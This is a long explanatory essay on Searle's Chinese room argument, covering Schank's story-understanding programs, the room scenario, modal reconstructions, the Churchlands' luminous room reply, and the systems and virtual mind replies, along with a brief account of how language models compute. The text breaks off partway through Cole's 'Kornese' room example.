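# Searle's Chinese room argument and whether AI systems understand

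## What did Searle imagine, and what was he arguing against?

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) introduced the Chinese room argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to challenge the idea that a computer could understand language, or have a mind at all, simply by running the right program. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching one written shape with another. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the man has no idea what any of them mean. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

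*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with twenty-seven commentaries. The journal's editor, Stevan Harnad, had not thought much of the manuscript. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, called the paper the most influential article of its kind that the journal had run, but said the overwhelming majority of people who wrote about the argument still thought it "dead wrong". The computer scientist Pat Hayes once defined cognitive science as the research programme of showing that Searle's argument is false.

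### The story-reading programs at Yale

Searle had in mind programs that Roger Schank and his students at Yale University built during the 1970s to read short stories and answer questions about them. This was difficult because stories leave most things out. Someone who hears that John ordered lobster and left a large tip will assume, without being told, that he ate the lobster. Schank stored this missing knowledge in advance as a "script", a stereotyped sequence of events for a familiar situation. In a restaurant, for example, one goes in, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, described scripts as "prepackaged sequences of causal chains".

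The program that used them was SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). It translated each sentence of a story into a notation for events, looked for a script that fitted, matched the story's people and objects to the script's roles, and filled in the steps the storyteller had skipped. *An Approach to the Organization of Mundane World Knowledge* (Cullingford, 1975) describes a version with three regular scripts, for riding a bus, riding a subway and eating in a restaurant. The restaurant script was the largest, at about 64,000 characters. SAM could also print a long paraphrase of a restaurant story in Chinese.

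*What Makes SAM Run?*, a paper by Lehnert, another member of the group, explains how the program found its answers. In her example, John orders lobster, gets it quickly, tips well and leaves. Asked what John ate, SAM answered "Lobster", and asked whether he enjoyed it, "Probably". For many why-questions, SAM consulted a fixed hierarchy of the goals in a restaurant visit and returned the goal that came next. Leaving comes after paying, so when asked why John paid the bill, SAM answered "So he could leave." The answer reads like a remark about John's motives, but SAM produced it by a short look-up in the hierarchy.

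Matching a story to a script could go wrong. The University of Pittsburgh's teaching slides, *Understanding Connected Text*, describe a case in which FRUMP, another script-based program, was given a headline saying that the Pope's death had shaken the Western Hemisphere and reported an earthquake. Searle assumed a program that never makes such mistakes, so his argument does not depend on them.

Searle gives two stories as an example. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In the other, he is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves the waitress a large tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, any reader will answer no for the first story and yes for the second, though neither story includes that detail. Schank's programs could answer similar questions in the same way.

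It is not entirely clear whether anybody believed that such a program *literally* understood the story. Schank's group did use the word. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) described SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand". In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, they wrote that if scripts were the basic elements of all stories, SAM "would be capable of understanding any story for which it had the knowledge". They also meant scripts to describe how people think. When experimenters found that people mix up stories about visits to the dentist with stories about visits to the doctor, Schank treated the result as a problem for his theory, since a mind with a separate script for each ought to keep them apart. But a researcher can talk of "understanding programs" without holding that they understand as people do, and Searle adds in a note that he is not saying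 Schank is committed to the claims under attack. For a plain statement of the view, Searle turns to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who had written that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings.

Searle called that view strong AI. It holds that a computer understands and has other mental states by virtue of running the right program. He split it into two claims about Schank's machines: that the machine literally understands the story, and that the program explains how *people* understand it. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance because writing a program forces a psychologist to make a hypothesis precise. He thought his argument did not depend on the details of scripts, and said it would work against any computer simulation of human mental life.

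### Inside the room

Searle proposes that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked on the theory's principles. So he imagines himself in the computer's place, locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He reads no Chinese and is not confident that he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a second batch, along with rules in English for correlating it with the first. They then give him a third batch and more English rules, which tell him what Chinese shapes to hand back in response to those in the third batch. He can follow the rules because he identifies the symbols entirely by their shapes, which is all Searle means by calling them "formal".

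The man in the room, the operator, does SAM's job by hand, following rules written in English. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the shapes he hands back "answers to the questions" and the English rules "the program".

Searle then adds a second task. The same people also give the operator stories and questions in English, which he reads and answers in the ordinary way. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His English answers are equally good. Summaries often omit the English task. Searle's own 1999 summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, has only boxes of symbols, an instruction book, and incoming questions. The omission matters because the English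 task serves as a control, with the same person giving equally good answers. He knows that the English story is about a hamburger, but in Chinese he knows only that one squiggle goes with another, and any difference between the two cases does not show in his answers.

Searle flatly rejects the first claim of strong AI. It seems to him "quite obvious" that he does not understand a word of the Chinese stories, and Schank's computer has nothing that he lacks. He allows that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English fully, French less well, and German even less. But he thinks his argument needs only the clear cases, and he counts the computer among them, along with his car and his adding machine. He says the computer's understanding is not partial but "zero".

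Searle is more careful about the second claim. He says outright that he has not disproved the possibility that he is also running a program when he understands English, only a more elaborate one. But he argues that the example removes the reason for believing this, since in the Chinese case he runs the program without understanding Chinese.

### What goes missing, and who thought it was there

Searle argues that the operator has syntax but no semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them by form alone, while semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it will print "4", but on Searle's view the programmer and the user link that numeral to the number four, and nothing in the machine does.

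Philosophers call the property at stake intentionality, which means being about something and has little to do with intending. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate, but a vague anxiety with no object is not about anything and so lacks intentionality. Maps and road signs are about things too, but only because people make them and read them in a certain way. Philosophers therefore distinguish original intentionality, which a thing has in itself, from derived intentionality, which its interpreters give it. The 1980 paper relies on this idea but does not use these terms. Searle remarks that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. He argues that the intentionality computers appear to have is likewise "solely in the minds of those who program them" and of those who use them.

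Strong AI drew on functionalism, a respectable theory of mind that defines a mental state by its causal role and not by the material that fills the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to being a doorstop, since a brick and a shoe both qualify if they hold the door. On this account, pain is whatever state plays the role of pain, so an extraterrestrial with no neurons could have it. The computational theory of mind is the form of functionalism in which the roles that matter are steps in processing information, so the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to hardware. A physical process that carries out an abstract program is called an implementation of it, and one program can have many implementations, including a man working through its steps with a pencil.

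Searle was also arguing against the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that we should count a computer as intelligent if it could pass for a human in a typed conversation. Searle thought this unashamedly behaviouristic, meaning that it treats the right behaviour as enough to show that something has a mind. The operator in the Chinese room would pass such a test in both English and Chinese, even though he understands only English.

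Harnad complains that Searle weakened his case by using the label "strong AI" for a position that nobody was quite ready to own. He restates it as three tenets that many people in the field did hold: mental states are implementations of the right computer program; the physical details of the implementation make no difference, so long as there is one; and no empirical test for mental states is stronger than the Turing test. If the hardware makes no difference, everything that runs the program must have whatever mental states come with it. Searle has a man run the program because only a person can tell us from the inside whether he understands Chinese.

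### What Searle did not claim

Searle held that machines can think, though readers often take his argument to deny it. He counted human beings as thinking machines, writing that "we are precisely such machines." He saw no reason in principle why an artificial machine could not think as well, if its builders gave it a nervous system sufficiently like ours. Brains with a different chemistry, such as those of hypothetical Martians, might also understand things. He called that an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

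Searle granted that a digital computer could think, in a thin sense, because almost anything can be described as running a program at some level, including brains, and brains think. But he denied that anything understands *solely* because it runs a program. He held that human understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain's biology, and that any artificial thinker would need powers equal to those. He left open which powers these are. That is a sizeable gap in his account of what produces understanding, but his claim that running a program isn't enough can stand without filling it.

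Searle's thought experiment assumes from the start that the program gives perfect answers. He was not setting a limit on what computers might one day do, so a machine that could talk about any story as well as a person does would not count against his argument.

### Forerunners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces several parts of Searle's 1980 scenario to much earlier work. In section 17 of his *Monadology*, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another, but nothing that explained a perception. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out, and he wrote one for chess. A person could follow it and produce strings such as "N–QB7" without needing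 to know that they were chess moves, or that chess existed.

"The Game", a 1961 Soviet story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, comes closer still. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The story's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. In 1978 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain signal each other. If functionalism is true and the pattern is that of a brain in pain, it seems that the nation as a whole should be in pain. Block expected his readers to find this hard to believe.

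Unlike the stadium and the nation, Searle's version has one person perform every step. Each student in Dneprov's stadium handled only a small part of the translation, so it is not surprising that none of them understood the sentence. Searle's operator, unlike the cogs in Leibniz's mill, is also capable of understanding a language, and we can ask him whether he understands Chinese.

### From rule book to language model

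SAM had information about restaurants because somebody had typed in a restaurant script. A language model, the kind of system behind present-day chatbots, has no such script. It is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, but they stay the same whatever text the model is given. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to recompute every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "savings". The numbers the layers produce are called activations, and they change with every input. At the end, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next, and the software picks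 one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them, so nobody has to choose them by hand. During training, the network processes text and at each point computes probabilities for the next token. A standard procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens the predictions are good, and developers usually then train the network to answer questions and carry out tasks. People write the training procedure and the general plan of the network, but they don't write a rule about burnt hamburgers. Whatever lets the model answer Searle's question about the angry customer is spread across the weights, where its developers can't look it up as Cullingford could look up a line of the restaurant script. Even so, the operator could in principle run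 a language model with pencil and paper, because each step is ordinary arithmetic. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, he would have to do roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions, which at one a second would take more than six thousand years per token.

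## How does the argument run, and which steps are disputed?

The Chinese room gives rise to two arguments. The narrow one is about a particular man and the language he answers in, and it depends on the story. Searle later stated the broad one, which is about all programs and all minds, in four short lines that do not mention a room. A reply that works against one argument may not work against the other.

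### One man running the program

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the narrow argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by deriving something false from it. Slightly reworded, it goes:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

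The conclusion follows because a single thing that runs a program without understanding refutes the claim that everything running that program understands. Strong AI makes such a claim. As Searle explained in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), an article for *Scientific American*, strong AI holds that a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, not just that it might be, because there is nothing more to thinking than running the program. On this view, even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have to think if it ran that program.

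Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, objected that the argument has the wrong target. He takes "AI proper" to be the claim that computers can think, or already do. He says the argument is an *ignoratio elenchi* against that claim, meaning that it proves something other than the point at issue. Searle could have accepted much of this, since in *Can Computers Think?* (1984) he called only the project of creating minds *solely* by designing programs "doomed from the start".

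The second premise has to cover every possible program, including those nobody has written, because strong AI requires only that at least one program be sufficient for understanding. Searle gets this generality by leaving the rule book's contents unspecified, since the operator only matches shapes whatever the rules are. The computer scientist Robert Damper thinks this omission ruins the argument. In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* (2004), he borrows the philosopher Roy Sorensen's term "undersupposing" for a thought experiment that leaves out so much that each reader fills in a different story. For example, Searle does not say how the program uses knowledge of the world or how it would recall the question before last.

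Damper added that Searle could not have supplied the details, because nobody knew how to write such a program. That was fair in 2004, but language models have since made it out of date. The rest of Damper's complaint still stands, though I think it matters less for the operator than for whatever else is in the room. It is hard to think of a rule book, short of a Chinese course, that would teach the operator what the shapes mean, but it is much harder to rule out that one could make a difference to something else in the room.

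The first premise is about the system that runs the program, and the second is about a man. The argument works only if these are the same thing. Searle's opponents were also inconsistent about what the system is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schank credits his group's computer with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper, but credits the program, SAM, in the text. If the system is the man together with his rule book and papers, the second premise describes only part of it, and the two premises do not conflict.

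### From syntax to minds

Searle first laid out the broad argument as a list of premises in 1984. The 1990 article has a tidier version, with three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

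One thing is sufficient for another if having the first guarantees having the second, and constitutive of it if the second consists of the first. To check the reasoning, suppose a program were sufficient for a mind. Minds have contents, so the program would be sufficient for contents too. But a program has only syntax, so syntax would be sufficient for semantics, which contradicts the third axiom.

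Few critics attack the second axiom. But Searle's list of common objections includes the view that semantics does not exist and that brains, too, only shuffle symbols. Anyone who accepts this view has to say that their own thought about hamburgers is not about hamburgers, at least not in the sense Searle intends.

The first axiom looks just as safe, but the word "program" is ambiguous. Searle means something abstract, with no physical properties. If the conclusion is about programs in that sense, strong AI's defenders can accept it, since nobody thinks that a printed program understands Chinese. Their claim is about running programs, which are physical processes. Damper reports a similar protest from the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that no serious AI researcher thinks syntax alone is enough. In Haugeland's view, something counts as a program only if a machine could carry it out,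 and the real disagreement is over which causal powers matter.

"Running a program" is also ambiguous. In the 1984 chapter, Searle says that the pen on his desk is a digital computer in a trivial sense, with the program "Stay there." If running a program took no more than that, nobody would expect it to produce understanding. The operator does far more. He has to find the right rule, apply it and go on to the next, and he would have handed back different symbols if the question had been different. Strong AI needs this more demanding sense, so the fact that a pen runs a program in the trivial sense is no evidence against it.

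### What would support the third axiom?

Searle's accounts of the third axiom differ. In the *Scientific American* article, he says the Chinese room demonstrated it. In 1984 he had said that the whole point of the story was to remind us of something we already knew. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he bases the argument on what he calls a "simple logical truth", that syntax and semantics are different and that having syntax is not enough for having semantics. It matters whether the room is support for the axiom or our verdict on the room already depends on it.

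Searle calls the axiom a "logical truth". He says that at one level it is true by definition, though he allows that people might define the terms differently. Some do. Rapaport (2010), for instance, was defending himself against the charge that he and Searle meant different things by "syntax" and "semantics". The axiom claims both that syntax and semantics are different and that syntax never guarantees semantics. Definitions can establish the first claim but can't so easily establish the second. For example, having three equal sides is a different property from having three equal angles, yet any triangle on a flat surface that has the first has the second.

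For the story to establish the axiom, the situation must be possible, and the operator must have all the syntax that strong AI requires. It must also be true that nothing in the room understands Chinese, whatever program is in the rule book, but the operator can directly report only on his own understanding.

In 1990 Searle added an argument that does not rely on the operator's report. Suppose the operator decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window takes them for stock market predictions. Searle asks whether the room now has a Chinese semantics, a chess semantics or both. He concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own, since people can read them in unlimited ways. This is convincing for a handful of shapes, but it is less clear that a second reading exists for a rule book that can keep up a fluent conversation. For the chess reading to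 work, the symbols would have to be consistently legal moves, which the operator cannot ensure just by deciding to treat them as chess.

### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) replied to Searle with *Could a Machine Think?* in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They agreed that the room does not understand Chinese and allowed that the third axiom might be true, but they denied that Searle was in a position to know it. They argued that the axiom carries "90 percent of the weight" of a conclusion almost identical to it, so assuming it begs the question against researchers whose programme rests on the idea that the right arrangement of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, could produce a mind.

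They illustrated the problem with a parallel argument about light. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance. It concludes that electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

A critic could have put this argument to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell shortly after 1864, when he proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third axiom, the critic would describe a man in a dark room who moves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so there should be light, yet the room is pitch-black. Maxwell could object that the man is moving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The critic would answer that speed is irrelevant because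 the room already contains everything the theory says is essential. Searle likewise insists that the operator's slowness makes no difference.

Maxwell could also say, correctly, that the room *is* full of light, but with a wavelength too long and an intensity too low for human eyes. The Churchlands expect people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. They think he could only insist that the third axiom was false, that the dark room showed nothing about the nature of light, and that physicists should find out whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. They recommend answering Searle the same way.

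The argument about light has the same form as Searle's, but its conclusion is false, so its third axiom must be false, however natural it seems to someone standing in the dark. A thought experiment that makes an axiom seem natural therefore doesn't prove it. This doesn't show that Searle's axiom is false, and the Churchlands do not say that it does.

The comparison fits the Churchlands' position less well than that of critics who think the room understands. Maxwell's room does contain faint light, whereas the Churchlands think the Chinese room contains no understanding. If they are right, at least one program that answers perfectly is not sufficient for understanding. They can still deny that this is true of every program, or that anyone could know it from Searle's story. Their own doubts about the symbol-manipulating programs of the time came from how badly these did at tasks that brains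 do quickly, such as recognising objects.

### Do symbols have causal powers?

Searle answered that light and symbols differ in kind. The electromagnetic account of light describes physical causes "right down to the ground", whereas zeros and ones have no physical powers. In his view, they can only, as symbols, cause the next step in the program when the machine is running, so there is nothing more to discover about them through further research.

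A real computer does have physical powers. Searle's own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and he saw no logical reason why they could not give off consciousness too, although he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. But any such consciousness would come from the hardware, which defenders of strong AI say is irrelevant. Searle therefore argues that the comparison with electromagnetic waves fails if they mean purely formal syntax, because it has no comparable powers. The comparison holds if they mean the physics of the machine, but then it does not support strong AI.

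Part of this seems right to me. Maxwell identified light with something physical that people could go on to measure, and nobody can measure the wavelength of a program. But Searle's choice leaves out a possibility he has just mentioned himself, that symbols in a running machine cause the next step. Machines made of very different materials can share a pattern of causes. A lift stops at the third floor because somebody pressed a button a minute ago. Relays, a chip or an attendant with a notebook can store that call, and in each case pressing the button causes the lift to stop. The pattern is causal, so it is more than abstract mathematics, but it isn't specific to the physics of relays. Functionalists think patterns of this kind are what matter about minds.

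Shaffer (2009) makes a similar point in a footnote to *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*. He says structural properties are as real as any others, so we can ask whether structure has the causal power to produce meaning, and Searle gives no argument that it doesn't. The question remains open, because a lift can store a call without understanding anything, and neither Shaffer nor the Churchlands show that a more elaborate structure would be different.

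The Churchlands also thought that the first axiom did not cover neural networks, the machines they had most hope for. They argued that a neural network turns one pattern of numbers into another and does not, at bottom, apply rules to symbols, so Searle's argument does not apply to it. Searle replied that a machine taking one step at a time can compute anything that a parallel machine can, and that people mostly ran neural networks on ordinary computers. I think Searle's reply is stronger, because a program that runs a neural network is as formal as any other, and the operator could do its arithmetic without knowing what any of the numbers were for.

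### Possible rooms and possible worlds

Nobody has built the room, so the argument depends on what is possible. Modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, can make this explicit. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, describe how Damper put the argument in modal form in 2006, using a pattern Sorensen devised for thought experiments meant to refute a theory. In the list below, □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", and A □→ B means "if A were so, B would be so".

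1. S: strong AI is true.
2. S → □I: if strong AI is true, then I is necessarily true.
3. (I ∧ C) □→ W: if I were true and Searle ran the program by hand (C), he would understand Chinese (W).
4. ¬◇W: it is not possible for him to understand Chinese in this way.
5. ◇C: it is possible for him to run the program by hand.

Mulder and Muller describe I only as the implementation of the Chinese program, but the argument works only if I is something like the principle that anyone who implements the program understands Chinese. The first two premises imply that this principle is necessarily true. By the fifth premise, Searle could run the program, so he could run it while the principle holds. He would then understand Chinese by the third premise, but by the fourth he can't.

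At least one of these claims must be false, and Searle rejects S. A critic who thinks no human could carry out the program rejects the fifth premise instead. One who thinks the operator might come to understand rejects the fourth, and one who thinks strong AI implies that the whole system would understand, not the man, rejects the second. This pattern helps sort the replies, but it requires that it be impossible for Searle to understand Chinese in the room, which is a stronger claim than the narrow argument's premise that he could run the program without understanding it.

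Mulder and Muller found that the five premises do not contradict one another. On the philosopher David Lewis's standard account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true by default when every situation in which A holds is too unlike the real world to consider. The third premise can be true in this empty way, and then nothing follows about whether Searle could understand Chinese. Mulder and Muller therefore add the premise that if I and C could both hold, and Searle would understand Chinese if they did, then he could understand Chinese. They could not imagine anyone seriously rejecting this premise, so the repair matters more to logicians than to Searle's critics.

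Shaffer's reconstruction bears more directly on the third axiom. He accepts the details of the story, since Searle is free to stipulate them, but finds that the step from "this story is possible" to "syntax is not sufficient for mental content" relies on the hidden premise that if the operator lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. To show that this premise could be false, he describes a possible world much like ours, except that a law of nature makes sufficiently rich systems of syntax give rise to meaning. An operator in that world would understand nothing if his rules were too simple, but would understand Chinese if they were richer. Shaffer sees no contradiction in this and compares it to the way liquidity emerges in our world.

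Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the modal scope of the premise. Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, explains the difference. If syntax is sufficient for semantics, every possible world with rich enough syntax also has semantics. To deny this, Searle needs only one possible world with that syntax but no semantics. Shaffer took him to mean that semantics *never* comes from syntax, a claim that one possible world where it does would refute.

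Feng agrees with Nute about the reading but thinks that neither of them settles whether the premise is true. Suppose Shaffer means that in his world syntax is necessarily sufficient for semantics. In S5, a widely used system of modal logic, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so syntax would be sufficient for semantics in every world, including ours, and Searle would be wrong. But then the innocent-looking premise that such a world is possible already implies the conclusion, and Shaffer can't support that premise just by seeing no contradiction in it. Feng compares Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers. No one had found a contradiction in either the conjecture or its denial, although one of them must contain one.

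Nute's correction helps Searle, but a possible world where a program runs without producing understanding rules out only that program. Defenders of strong AI can agree that some programs fail and say that a richer one would succeed. Searle needs at least one such world for *each* program they might propose, so even the modal version of his argument depends on leaving the rule book's contents unspecified.

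### Ways out

A critic of the narrow argument has to reject one of its two premises. Rejecting the second means saying that the operator would understand Chinese after all, or that he could not run the program. Rejecting the first means saying that, according to strong AI, something other than the operator understands Chinese. The first is easier to reject because the critic can still believe everything Searle reports about himself, but the critic must then say what does the understanding.

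Most critics will have to deny the third axiom to escape the broad argument. Anyone who says that the whole room understands Chinese purely because it runs the program already denies it. A critic who accepts the axiom can still think that some computers understand, if they have something besides syntax, such as cameras and arms, but that is no longer strong AI as Searle defined it. Critics can also say that the first axiom is true only of programs on paper, and that a running program has a causal structure as well. This is less controversial than it might seem, since Searle grants that symbols in a running machine cause the next step, but it helps only if causal structure can give a state its meaning.

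On the modal version, a critic can accept the third axiom in its strict sense, that syntax does not *guarantee* semantics, and still hold that computers could understand. The link between rich syntax and meaning might be a law of nature that holds in some possible worlds but not others. Computers in the worlds where it holds would understand what they were saying, and Shaffer remarks that ours may be one of them. To answer this, Searle would have to show that a room built in our world would lack understanding, not merely that such a room is possible.

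## Could the whole system understand although the man does not?

Supporters of the systems reply, the reply Searle met most often, accept that the operator does not understand Chinese. But he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the batches of Chinese writing and the paper he uses for his working. They say that the whole system understands the stories.

The philosopher Georges Rey, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared the operator to a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the chip that carries out a program's instructions. At any moment, a chip running SAM holds only an instruction or two and a few numbers, while the restaurant script and the record of the story are in the computer's memory. Likewise, if the hamburger burned twenty sentences ago, the operator doesn't need to remember it, because the marks on his scratch paper record it.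 Someone who believed that SAM understood stories would not have looked for the understanding in the chip alone.

Some supporters go further and say that the room does understand. The inventor Ray Kurzweil held that if a system appears able to understand Chinese, it "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". This assumes that the right behaviour is enough for understanding, which Searle's story was meant to put in doubt. Searle complained that the reply "simply begs the question", since its supporters had given no reason to think that the system understands.

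The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, agrees with Searle that SAM understood nothing. But he points out that Searle infers, without argument, that the system cannot do what the man cannot do. The inference can fail, since a company may sell pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner has never sold any. One can object to the inference without believing that the room understands anything, and the narrow argument fails unless Searle can justify it.

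### Memorising the rule book

To argue that the whole system does not understand Chinese either, Searle gets rid of the room. Suppose the operator memorises the rules and all the Chinese writing, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. He still has no idea which Chinese word means "hamburger", or that the story is about a restaurant. Searle concludes that the system does not understand either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him." He says he is embarrassed to give even this answer, because he finds it hard to believe that combining a man who knows no Chinese with bits of paper could produce a system that understands it.

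Searle's reply that the operator could memorise everything works well against anyone who thought the paper in the room supplied something he lacked for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the reply with the "extended mind", the later idea that a forgetful man's notebook can serve as his memory. If moving information from a head into a notebook preserves an ability, then moving it back should too. So if the room understood Chinese, that understanding should still exist somewhere after the operator has memorised everything. Searle needs the further claim that it would have to be the operator's own understanding.

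Copeland sets out what the answer assumes. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. The operator has memorised the whole system, so the system is part of him.
2. The operator does not understand Chinese.
3. If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.
4. So the system does not understand Chinese.

The reasoning is now valid, but Searle never defends the third line, and Copeland thinks it is false. He imagines AI researchers who kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his brain, without disturbing his other faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. When the researchers type in formulas, that area of his brain produces proofs. The man watches the screen without following any of it, so a part of him can prove theorems that he cannot prove himself.

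Searle could insist that the man *can* prove them, whatever he says, because his brain is doing so. But then someone's sincere statement that he can't do something would no longer show that he can't, and Searle's argument needs the operator's sincere "I don't understand Chinese" to show that he doesn't understand it.

Searle might instead apply the principle only to understanding, and not to things like proving theorems, which a machine can do without having a mind. Copeland doubts that this would help. He notes that Searle saw nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English, so Searle can't object that only whole people can understand. The restricted principle might still be true, but Searle would have to give a reason for it, and the memorised rule book does not provide one.

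### Two subsystems in one head

Searle expected his opponents to say that the man who has memorised everything contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answered that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which. He added that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, because the man follows rules written in English.

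Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem fits what the *man* knows while he works. A supporter of the systems reply will say that the subsystem has more than this, including a record of the story, information about restaurants and a procedure that uses both to answer questions. The two sides disagree about whether this amounts to knowing what the Chinese words refer to. Every Chinese answer does depend on the man's English, but that is weak evidence that the subsystem doesn't understand, since a person's understanding also depends on cells that understand nothing.

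Searle also objected that the reply would attribute minds to too many things. He argued that at some level of description his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, so if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things. Supporters of strong AI can answer that they never claimed any program would do, and that stomachs do not answer questions about stories. Searle thought this did not help because the Chinese symbols, unlike the food, are treated as information only by people outside the system, an objection that no longer relies on the operator's report of what he understands.

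*Searle's Inside Man*, an essay by the blogger Zinbiel, gives the room two slots, one for questions in Chinese and one for questions in English. The English questions go straight to the operator. After a long conversation in Chinese about burgers, somebody asks him in English whether he knows what they have been discussing, and he doesn't. The same question in Chinese gets the answer "Of course I know." The English answer comes from the operator's own brain, without the rule book, so it is poor evidence about a system whose answers depend on the rule book. The Chinese answer is also poor evidence, because a program designed to talk like a person would give it whether or not anything understood.

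John Haugeland made a related objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Searle imagines consciously carrying out the steps that, according to a theory, are sufficient for *another* mind. Haugeland thought Searle's failure to understand Chinese was therefore irrelevant, since the theory predicts something only about the resulting mind, not about the person carrying out the steps. Ned Block and David Cole argued that the man who memorises everything would not become the Chinese-speaking system. He would be more like someone with multiple personalities, with one person in his head who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese.

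### The virtual mind reply

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, compared the man to Robert Louis Stevenson's Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy argued that Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions for understanding. In Stevenson's novel the two take turns with one body, whereas here Jekyll exists because Hyde is working through a program.

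The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply and traces it to two of the commentaries on Searle's paper, one by Marvin Minsky and one by Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. It resembles the systems reply but differs about what understands. On the systems reply, the man together with his rules and papers understands. On the virtual mind reply, running the program creates a new mind that understands, and this mind is neither the man nor the whole system. Similarly, a video game can contain a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, though neither description fits the console. Strong AI would then be the claim that a running computer *creates* understanding, not that the computer itself understands.

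"Virtual" is used here as in "virtual machine", a computer that exists because a program on another computer does its work. The computer scientist William Rapaport, in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, gives the example of his research group's program CASSIE, which was meant to model a mind. CASSIE ran on a system for representing knowledge, which was written in the programming language Lisp. On one of the group's computers, another program translated the Lisp into the language C and then into the machine's own code. An engineer can describe what is happening at any of these levels, and much of what is true at one is false or meaningless at another.

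Cole supported the reply by considering what people might ask the room. Schank's programs answered questions about a third person in a restaurant, but Searle meant his argument to cover programs that can talk about anything. So people outside might ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast. His memories, opinions and personality would not affect them, apart from his willingness to keep working, so if anyone means these answers, it isn't Searle.

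The philosophers Tim Maudlin and David Chalmers reached similar conclusions. Maudlin said that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds in the same place at the same time. Chalmers described the operator as a "demon" who only helps carry out the causal process, and thought we might regard the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space".

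### One program that answers in two languages

Cole went further with an example he called the "Kornese" room. The operator now has a very large program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, but its two halves share no information. The speaker who answers in Chinese and the one who answers in Korean each have their own memories and opinions, and each says he doesn't know the other's language.

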